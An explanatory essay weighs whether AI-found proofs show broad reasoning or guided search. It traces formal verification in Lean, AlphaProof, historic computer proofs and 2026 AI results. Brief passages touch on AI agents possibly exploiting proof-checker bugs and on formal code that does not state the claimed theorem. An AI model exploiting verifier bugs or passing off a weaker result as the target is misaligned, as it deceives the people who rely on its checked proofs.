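# Do hard machine proofs show broad understanding or narrow search?

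## What is being asked, and how machines find proofs

Computer-assisted proof means using computers to find or check mathematical proofs. It first drew wide attention in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem, that four colors are enough for any map. For decades afterwards, people supplied the ideas and machines did the calculating or checking. AI systems now find whole arguments. In 2026 they proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers.

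Some observers see these results as evidence that AI systems reason well in general. Others see them as evidence that a fast machine can search well wherever a computer can check the answers. Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions. The first is whether a machine proof helps mathematicians understand why the theorem is true. The second is whether the system that found the proof understands the mathematics in it. The third is whether success at proof is evidence that the system would do well at other work, such as designing an experiment or choosing a research problem.

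How much people can learn from a machine's proof does not show how capable the machine is at other things. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof is a library of 17 million lines of code, and that when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released it, tried to produce a readable version, he got more than 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. People cannot yet learn much from that, but it does not show that Claude, the language model Alpöge worked with, is weak at anything else. AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind built in 2024, is close to the opposite case. Two mathematicians read its competition proofs and marked them under the contest's ordinary rules, but the system can produce only proof steps and estimates of how many steps remain, so it has no performance outside proof to examine.

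### What a proof assistant checks

An ordinary proof is prose that persuades other mathematicians, and it skips whatever a trained reader can fill in. About a century ago David Hilbert gave a stricter definition, which Nesterov (2026) restates in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Under this definition, a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if it is the last entry on such a list. Someone who knew no mathematics could check such a proof line by line.

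A formal proof meets that standard because every step is written in a language whose rules a computer can check. A person could in principle check the steps by hand, but Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are generally so many that software has to do it. This software is called a proof assistant, and it also helps people or AI systems write formal proofs. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the main reason to use it is the large body of mathematics already in its shared library, mathlib. Turning an ordinary proof into a formal proof is called formalization.

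Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of the statement "for all P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold" is a function. It takes a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q, and returns the pair in the opposite order. A component of Lean called the kernel checks that the first part of the output is a proof of Q and the second a proof of P. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the kernel would reject it, because the first part would be a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

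People rarely write such objects directly. They use tactics, which are small programs that transform the current goal and build the proof object in the background. A mistake in a tactic does no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds. For the same reason, it is reasonable to accept a proof from a source that nobody trusts, including an AI system, once the kernel has checked it. The kernel itself must then be correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the kernel and in other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with more independently written checkers and with checkers that are themselves formally proved correct. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

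People still have to confirm two things. The first is which axioms the proof uses. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom, and it has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps still to fill. A single command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard axioms: a choice principle, a rule that statements that imply each other are equal, and a rule about quotients. If the theorem depends on an unfilled gap, the list will have an extra entry.

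The other question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which the kernel cannot check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for a user to redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mismatches with no intent to deceive are more common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code attached. Of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had never claimed that the code did so. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper.

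The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as "malicious" when setting out how strictly to check proofs, and recommends that a person write the intended statement in a separate file. A tool then rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares what it proves with that file. Volunteers did this for the Riemann proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records, using a statement that experts had already vetted for mathlib. Even then, a kernel's acceptance establishes only that the statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that novelty and mathematical importance need separate evidence.

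A field is checkable if right answers in it can be checked easily and reliably. Few fields are, and this matters for how machines learn. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organization that develops Lean, argues in Asterisk that mathematics is unusual because it is far more open-ended than chess or Go, yet a computer can score an attempted proof as definitely as a finished game. Essays have no comparable scorer, so people have to judge them, which limits how many can be judged.

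### Going through every case

The oldest way for a machine to settle a theorem is the exhaustive check, which works through a finite list of cases. For example, a square number never leaves remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 4. There are infinitely many squares, but the remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n, so it is enough to check four cases, which give 0, 1, 0 and 1. A person found this reduction, but a machine could check the cases without understanding the claim. The proof of the four color theorem works the same way, with far more cases.

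Lean's "decide" tactic handles small checks of this sort by running a procedure that determines whether a statement is true. A faster version runs compiled code, so the user must trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean lists this extra assumption as an axiom.

In principle, a machine could find proofs by listing every possible deduction until the wanted theorem appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows why this fails in practice, using a deliberately silly example. The example starts with k statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the round before with "and". Each round roughly squares the count, so there are about k to the power 2ʲ statements after j rounds. Ten statements yield about 10³² new ones after five rounds, all of them true whenever the original ten are, and none of them interesting. Any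 practical prover therefore needs guided search, which tries steps in an order based on some judgment of how promising they are. People can write that judgment as rules, or a system can learn it.

### AlphaProof: learning to search inside Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by treating proof as a one-player game. The position is Lean's current list of hypotheses and goals, and a move is a tactic, written as a line of text. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the search reaches its computing limit. Each move subtracts one point, so the shortest proof scores highest. If a move splits the goal into several parts, the score is that of the longest branch, which rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

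A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and produces candidate tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. It writes the tactics itself rather than choosing them from a fixed list. One example tactic in the paper sets p equal to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is the key step in a classic proof that there is always a prime larger than n, since no number from 2 to n divides n! + 1.

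The search builds a tree of positions. From a position s it follows the tactic a that maximizes

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q is high when few steps seem to remain after a. π is the probability the network gave to a, and τ sharpens or flattens those probabilities. N(s) is the number of times the search has followed any tactic from s, N(s,a) is the number of times it has followed a, and c(s) sets the weight on exploring. The second term shrinks each time the search follows a, so the search gradually moves from a favored tactic that keeps failing to tactics it has tried less.

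The network's training had three stages. It first learned to predict text in about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from the human-written proofs in mathlib. The main stage was reinforcement learning, which here meant rewarding the network for attempts that Lean accepted. Far too few formal problems existed for this, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they could still be used for training because the system could try to prove or disprove them. Only successful proofs and disproofs went back into the network as training data. This stage alone took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

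For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it had seen the question. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. The idea comes from George Pólya's advice to people to approach a hard problem through an easier related one.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They had help, which affects what the score shows. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, a Gemini model guessed candidate answers to the questions that asked for one, and each of AlphaProof's three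 solutions took two to three days of problem-specific training. The result is now outdated as a measure of ability, but AlphaProof's method is still the clearest published example of a prover whose search an outsider can distinguish from the model that guides it.

### General models that reason in words

Most of the recent results come instead from general language models, the kind that also write code and answer questions. They work on a problem in ordinary language, writing out attempts, finding errors and starting again. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, but usually with a weaker check than Lean. Hubert and colleagues list the common options as comparing a final answer with a known solution, or having another fallible system compare the reasoning with a reference proof. These models still caught up quickly. Barkeshli and colleagues note that Google DeepMind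 and OpenAI both announced gold-medal performance by their reasoning models at the 2025 Olympiad.

Search still takes place, though it is harder to see. Some of it happens within one long piece of reasoning, as the model tries an approach and drops it. Some happens across many independent attempts at the same problem, and a person, another model or a proof assistant picks the ones that hold up. In larger setups, several agents (copies of a model with tools and separate assignments) divide the problem into lemmas and share results. A person may guide the work throughout. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

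A proof may be formalized after it is found, or not at all. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who all express some unease about the rush to formalize, judge AI to be remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. These are separable skills. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working from a 1995 exposition of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). The model supplied an enormous amount of detail, but the mathematical strategy was some thirty years old. OpenAI's October papers show the risk of leaving proofs unformalized. Fewer than half came with any Lean code, and three papers without code have since been retracted over a sign error (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

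AlphaProof could only prove things. A general model uses the same network for proofs, programs and research plans, so people can now measure whether skill at one goes along with skill at the others.

### Search and the guide

Evidence that a machine searched for a proof need not count against understanding, because the machine may need some understanding to choose which steps to try. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, a prover has 30 possible steps at each point, and only one sequence works. There are 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A machine that tried a thousand a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

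If the same machine has a guide that ranks the 30 options at each point and always puts the right one first or second, it can ignore the other 28. That leaves 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which it can try in under eighteen minutes. The guide has cut the number of sequences by a factor of 3.3 × 10²³, but the machine still has to search the remaining million, and nearly everything it tries may fail. A guide that always ranked the right step first would leave no search to do.

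It is a strong assumption that the guide always has the right step in its top two. If it did so 95% of the time, independently at each point, the narrowed search would contain the full proof only about 36% of the time. To guard against this, AlphaProof draws extra tactics at positions that its search keeps revisiting. Actual proving is also harder than the example because the prover isn't given 30 options and has to generate steps itself, including the one with n! + 1.

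So the use of search does little to answer the question, and the dispute is over what the model guiding the search has learned. It might have learned surface regularities, such as that goals of a certain shape can usually be solved by a certain tactic. Or it might have learned something closer to why a line of argument should work, which would also help with unfamiliar kinds of problems. On familiar problems, both could produce the same rankings of what to try next.

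AlphaProof's training record is some evidence that its proofs reflect more than search. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations (single passes down the search tree), a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. Training had improved the network's guidance, so the system needed less search. Memorization is unlikely to explain the result, because the team kept formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data and removed problems that closely resembled them. With the largest computing budget, however, the system solved over 70% of the algebra and number theory problems in that set but only about 20% of the combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians must keep inventing new ones. Their experiments did not test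 whether AlphaProof could do that.

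## Computer-assisted proofs from the four color theorem to proof assistants

AlphaProof learned which steps to try. In earlier programs, people supplied that judgment, either by writing it into the code or by doing most of the thinking before the computer started. The older proofs are useful comparisons because it is usually clear what the people contributed and what the computer did.

### The four color theorem

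In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colors were enough to color a map of the counties of England so that no two counties sharing a border had the same color, and he asked whether the same was true of every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it contained a mistake that no one found for eleven years. Every correct proof since has used Kempe's method.

Suppose some maps need five colors, and take one with the fewest regions. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of regions, borders and corners, implies that the average region has fewer than six neighbors, so some region has at most five. Shrinking that region to a point gives a smaller map, which must therefore have a four-coloring. If the missing region had three neighbors, a color is left over for it.

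If the missing region had four neighbors, they might use all four colors, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbor belongs to a patch made up of every red or green region that can be reached from it without crossing another color. If this patch does not include the green neighbor, swapping red and green throughout the patch frees red for the missing region. If it does include the green neighbor, the patch separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the patch that contains the blue neighbor then leaves the yellow neighbor unchanged and frees blue. Either way, the map has a four-coloring after all.

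Kempe was wrong to think that two such swaps would also always work for a region with five neighbors, because one swap can rearrange the patches the other depends on.

The eventual proof replaced single regions with larger groups, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample to the theorem, usually because color swaps like Kempe's can adjust any coloring of the rest of the map until it extends to the configuration. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. If every member of an unavoidable set is reducible, no smallest counterexample exists, and the theorem follows. Kempe's set, single regions with two to five neighbors, was unavoidable, but his proof failed because the region with five neighbors is not reducible.

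Heinrich Heesch found a method, called discharging, for proving that a set is unavoidable. It assigns each region a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbors. If three regions meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12. The method then moves charge between nearby regions according to fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so at least one region must end up with positive charge. The last step is to list every neighborhood that could leave a region with positive charge and find a member of the set in each.

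The four color proof needed a computer to test whether configurations were reducible, which means going through the colorings of the ring of regions around each one. A ring of six regions has 31 essentially different colorings, and a ring of fourteen has 199,291 (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four color theorem first partly because of their strategy. Others were collecting hundreds of reducible configurations and hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken started with the unavoidable set and built it from configurations that looked likely to be reducible. In the final version, they used 487 discharging rules and worked through about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand, while computers tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. If a test took more than 90 minutes on the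 slower of their two main machines, they replaced the configuration. A person working 40 hours a week would have needed about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 errors in 700 pages of the hand-written part, most of them typos, and corrected all but 50 herself. Such errors did not threaten the proof, because one bad configuration was easy to replace with others.

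Most mathematicians accepted that the theorem was true, but many were disappointed. Ian Stewart complained that the proof made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and philosophers debated whether it was a proof at all. Asvin G. (2025) still holds, in *The Second Machine Turn*, that the proof gave people no conceptual understanding. That seems fair about the list of configurations but too harsh on the method, discharging, which has since become a standard tool in graph theory, as Thomas (1998) notes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

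### Later proofs of the same theorem

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof, and gave up after a week. They worried most about the part done by hand, since nobody had independently checked all of it. They spent a year making their own proof instead, announced it in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (Robertson et al., 1996), and published it in full in 1997. It has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and it uses a computer for both halves of the argument. Some of the rules have a geometric meaning, and the team found the others by trial and error.

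The new proof was still not surveyable, meaning that no person could read and check all of it. The unavoidability half alone is about 13,000 lines long. A person could check any one line, but Thomas admits that the team lacked the persistence to check them all. Other people wrote their own programs and got the same results.

The simplification produced new mathematics. Appel and Haken's proof gave a method for coloring a map of n regions in time proportional to n⁴, and the new proof cut this to n². At a million steps a second, a map of 1,000 regions would take one second instead of eleven and a half days. Thomas's student Tom Fowler also extended the argument to prove a 1977 conjecture about which maps have only one four-coloring, apart from renaming the colors.

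Running a program many times does not reveal the programmer's mistakes, so in 2000 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to prove part of the 1997 code correct in Coq, a proof assistant older than Lean. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had proved the right property of the code. Gonthier (2008) explains in *Formal Proof* that he could settle this only by formalizing the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

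A ring of fourteen regions has about 20 million cases to consider, too many to write out. Gonthier instead wrote a procedure that tests reducibility and proved once that whenever it returns "yes", the configuration is reducible. Coq could then run the procedure as a step in checking the proof, so the formal proof for each configuration is only a few lines long.

The enormous calculation was the easiest part to formalize, taking a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took a few years. Ordinary accounts of the proof draw maps in the plane and rely on the reader to see what is inside or outside a loop, which Coq cannot do. Gonthier replaced the drawing with a finite set of points and three functions, e, n and f, which move a point around an edge, a corner and a region. Applying f, then n, then e must return every point to where it started. He stated a version of the Jordan curve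 theorem, which says that a closed curve has an inside and an outside, in these terms and showed that it is equivalent to Euler's formula. As far as he knew, this was a new definition of a flat map.

Gonthier concluded that formal proof "compels us to understand why a proof works". Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, adds that formalizing a proof very often forces people to make the original clearer. For the four color theorem, the people formalizing the proof better understood how the parts of the argument fit together. But the 633 configurations were still a list, and the formal proof gave no shorter reason why four colors are enough.

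*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer list, with over 8,200 configurations, and arguably explains more. Earlier proofs showed only that a map must contain one place where it can be simplified, located where the charge is positive. The new proof shows that such places also occur in large areas where the charge is zero, so their number grows in proportion to the map's size. A program can therefore simplify the map in many places at once, which reduces the coloring time to roughly n log n.

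The computer had to rule out more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighborhoods, which was feasible only because the team worked out how to group them. All the checks then took a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. Similar flat areas exist in maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, and the team is now trying to prove coloring theorems for those. So the number of cases in a proof is a poor measure of how much people can learn from it. Carsten Thomassen, a team member, told Quanta Magazine for *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) that he would still like a proof that needs no computer.

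### The Robbins conjecture

In the four color proofs, people devised the argument and the computer checked the cases. In 1996 a program called EQP found an argument itself. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had written the program and given it a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s Edward Huntington had shown that three equations are enough to generate all of Boolean algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is

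n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could take the place of the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This equation holds in Boolean algebra because the left-hand side simplifies to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is just x. The hard part was to show that every system that obeys Robbins's equations also obeys all the other Boolean laws. Robbins and Huntington could not prove this, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski, who also gave the problem to students and visitors.

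People had already made the problem easier. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved that it is enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C), as McCune records in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*. EQP searched for such a pair by repeatedly substituting equals for equals and simplifying the results, and it had a proof after eight days. It used general rules for handling equations and gave priority to short ones, but it had no knowledge specific to this problem.

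The core of that proof is only 15 steps long, but it is very hard to follow because the substitutions are long and nothing in them suggests why anyone would make them. A short proof can evidently give as little insight as a long one. The theorem also led to little. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments* (1996), a response to the New York Times report on the proof, lists a few theoretical applications and no practical ones.

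### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if every whole number is colored red or blue, at least one triple is all one color. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored without such a triple, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

Finding one coloring proves the first half of that claim, but the second half covers all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The three researchers translated the problem into logic by giving each number a variable that is true if the number is red, and each triple two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. They then gave these conditions to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions or proves that there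 is none.

A SAT solver rules out many colorings at once by working out the consequences of a few choices. If it makes 3 and 4 red, for example, then 5 has to be blue, so 12 and 13 cannot both be blue. When a chain of such consequences ends in a contradiction, the solver records a new condition that excludes every coloring with the same conflict. This problem was still too big to solve in one piece, so Heule and his colleagues split it into about a million smaller ones, using a rule they had designed to choose the splits. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

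The resulting proof fills about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. It settles the question but contains no hint of why the limit is 7,825. The technique carried over to other work, and in 2017 Heule used it on another coloring problem to produce a proof ten times as large.

### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. Its plan resembles that of the four color theorem's proof. Any denser packing would have to contain an unusually dense cluster, made up of a sphere and its near neighbors. Hales reduced the possible clusters to a list of several thousand and used a computer to show that none of them is dense enough, which required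 solving about 100,000 optimization problems and proving many inequalities.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they had found no serious mistake, but they had run out of energy to keep checking. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

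By then, Hales had started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take about twenty years of work. A team of about twenty people finished the proof in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

Flyspeck's main product was certainty, but Hales also rewrote the proof before formalizing it, using a simpler way of dividing up the space around each sphere. He then used the new version to prove other conjectures, including one that packings in which every sphere touches twelve others must consist of hexagonal layers. The final comparison of thousands of clusters was still too large for a person to survey. As with the four color theorem, formalization improved the parts of the argument that people had to rethink and had little effect on the parts they left to the computer.

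### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged users of proof assistants to check the proof of a theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. He and Dustin Clausen had worked on new foundations for parts of analysis that would let mathematicians use algebraic methods there, and the project depended on this theorem. Scholze wrote that it might be his most important theorem so far. He asked for a formal proof because he was not completely sure of the existing one and suspected that few people had read the details, not because of long calculations.

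A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean. They had verified the hardest part by June 2021 and the whole theorem by July 2022.

Halfway through the formalization, Scholze said he had learned what makes the proof work. The proof moves a problem about the real numbers to a more complicated number system. He had known that this move was necessary, but not why. To formalize one standard lemma, the group had to work out a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Seeing this laid out, Scholze realized that the move turns a non-convex problem into a convex one, which is much easier to handle. Commelin also found that a simple explicit construction could replace some advanced theory used in the original proof.

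People, not Lean, found both of these improvements, while going back over the argument more carefully than they would otherwise have done. Lean helped by keeping track of the proof. Scholze had struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once, and Lean always displayed exactly what remained to be shown.

### When AI writes the formal proof

For most of this history, writing a formal proof took far more effort than writing an ordinary one. Adam Marblestone observes in Asterisk that people mostly used proof assistants at the last stage, to check work after the creative part was done. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over much of the labor of formalizing proofs.

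One of these systems is Gauss, built by Math, Inc. In September 2025 it completed a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this as a goal for volunteers in early 2024. In early 2026 Gauss completed formal proofs of two famous theorems about packing spheres in higher dimensions.

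Maryna Viazovska had found the densest packing in 8 dimensions in 2016, and she and four colleagues settled the 24-dimensional case soon afterwards. Neither proof looks anything like Hales's. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown earlier that a single function can limit the density of every packing at once. Suppose that f is zero or negative at every distance of r or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂, which expresses f as a combination of waves, is never negative. Then no packing can have a density greater than

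f(0) / f̂(0) × (the volume of a ball of radius r/2)

Viazovska constructed a function for which this limit exactly equals the density of a known packing, so no packing can be denser. The proof has no long list of cases, and specialists could read all of it.

Mathematicians including Viazovska had been formalizing the 8-dimensional proof in Lean since 2024, and Gauss worked from their detailed plan. As with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people had already found the mathematical strategy, but the AI still had to work out and prove the many steps that published proofs leave out. Its success is therefore evidence that it can follow a sophisticated argument closely enough to fill the gaps, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the argument.

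It is less clear what people gain, apart from certainty and a larger library of formal mathematics. Gonthier and Scholze learned something because formalizing the proofs made people rethink them. When an AI does the formalizing, nobody has to rethink the proof. The AI may well come across a simplification like Commelin's, but mathematicians will benefit only if it points out the simplification or someone looks for it in the code.

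### Hard theorems and narrow programs

People occasionally made large claims for the early programs. Appel and Haken wrote that a program they used while developing their discharging method combined the tricks they had given it into strategies cleverer than their own. In a passage that Wilson quotes, they said they felt it had surpassed them "in some aspects of the 'intellectual' as well as the mechanical parts" of the task. When EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, someone announced it on a mailing list under the heading *breakthrough in AI*.

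Neither claim implied that the program could reason about anything else. Appel and Haken's program worked only on maps, and EQP worked only on equations. Yet EQP solved a problem that very good mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years. So proving a difficult theorem has never been enough by itself to show broad ability. This precedent does not settle the question for today's language models, because they can also attempt other kinds of work, and people can test how well they do it.

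## How AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

General language models caught up with specialized provers in July 2025, and sixteen months later one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The amount people contributed varied widely over this period and did not steadily shrink as the theorems got harder.

### Gold-medal scores in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tried a general language model on that year's problems. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limits. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the score needed for gold.

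Neither model needed the expert translation or problem-specific training that AlphaProof had relied on a year earlier. People instructed the models beforehand and graded the proofs afterwards. The contest's coordinators graded Google's entry, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Google's model was a version of Gemini called Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once. But Google had also trained it on a collection of good solutions and included general tips for Olympiad problems in its instructions.

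Both models failed on the sixth problem. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and each column. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal bare and takes 4,048 tiles. The best one takes 2,112, and a solver has to think of its quite different pattern before proving that 2,112 is the minimum. The problem is in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject.

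Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages, and a very good student can solve one in about an hour and a half. The 2025 scores therefore could not show whether the models would find anything new. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first well-known open problem solved by a language model (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

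### A new bound on the zeros of the zeta function

For a number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so fill a plane. It is easy to prove that the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is also zero at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line, called the critical line.

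The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than √x · log x / (8π) for every x above 2,657. At a million, that limit is about 550. A single zero to the right of the line would eventually push the error past the limit.

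Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which compared formulas with known zeros thousands of times and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

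One of the main steps came from an assignment that failed. The coordinating copy of Claude had told a subagent to bound the number of zeros off the line by a particular method. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the subagent found that the method did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The episode took three hours and 34 minutes.

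Claude built a quadratic form from the zeros. A quadratic form is an expression such as x² + 3xy − y², in which every term has degree two, and it can be positive in some directions and negative in others. In Claude's form, zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off the line give negative ones. Claude then had to show that many directions are positive.

The inequality Claude used is related to a simple fact about lists of numbers. If the numbers have a positive total T and their squares add up to S, then at least T²/S of them are positive. For example, if the total is 10 and the squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive. Claude could calculate the corresponding totals for its form from the primes, without knowing where the zeros are.

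Hugh Montgomery had made a similar deduction in 1973, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Several mathematicians had since found ways to use his techniques without that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The resulting theorem is slightly stronger than the headline figure, because *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* also proves that the zeros it counts on the line are simple, which means that the function's slope is not zero there.

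This result came as a paper that specialists could read. Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied it and wrote a shorter account for experts. Outside specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston also examined it. Claude worked with another Anthropic employee to formalize the proof in Lean.

No person supplied the mathematical approach, which makes this the clearest 2026 example of what a model can do with little guidance. But Claude did not do what Sumner asked. Scientific American noted that it quickly gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and turned to a related question. Anthropic did not expect the new techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

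### Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f an outside force, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right-hand side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, or singularity, in which the speed becomes infinite somewhere in the fluid within a finite time. The prize rules allow an outside force as long as it is smooth.

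On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a blowup can happen. Real fluids consist of molecules, so they won't reach infinite speed, but the equations allow it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI found the proof. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean.

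If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used about a hundred years of agent time in under four days. They sent each other almost 5 million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the project, but the agents worked on the proof autonomously.

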